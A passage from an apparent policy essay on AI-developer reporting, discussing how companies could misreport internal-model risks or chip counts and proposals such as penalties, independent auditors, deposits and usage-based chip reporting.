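The hardest objection to answer is that companies could game the figures, since they would supply most of them. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily verify a report on internal models and a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because false claims would stay on record. That seems optimistic for a figure that nobody outside the company can ever check. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for false reports and independent auditors to detect them. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they keep reporting in good faith.

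Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Pistillo and colleagues think the planted-flaw tests probably make detection look better than it is, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. If reviewers got better at spotting tests, the miss rate would fall even if they caught no more real problems.

Chip counts are less vulnerable, because a company needs them for its own accounts and auditors can compare them with invoices. Companies could still count differently without lying. If C rented 1.5 million H100-equivalents from B and both companies reported them, the total would be 11.5 million instead of 10 million. The agency would have to tell every company to report the chips it uses, whoever owns them. Outsiders could then compare the published total with estimates of chip sales. If the total rose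 faster than sales could explain, that would suggest that the reports were wrong.
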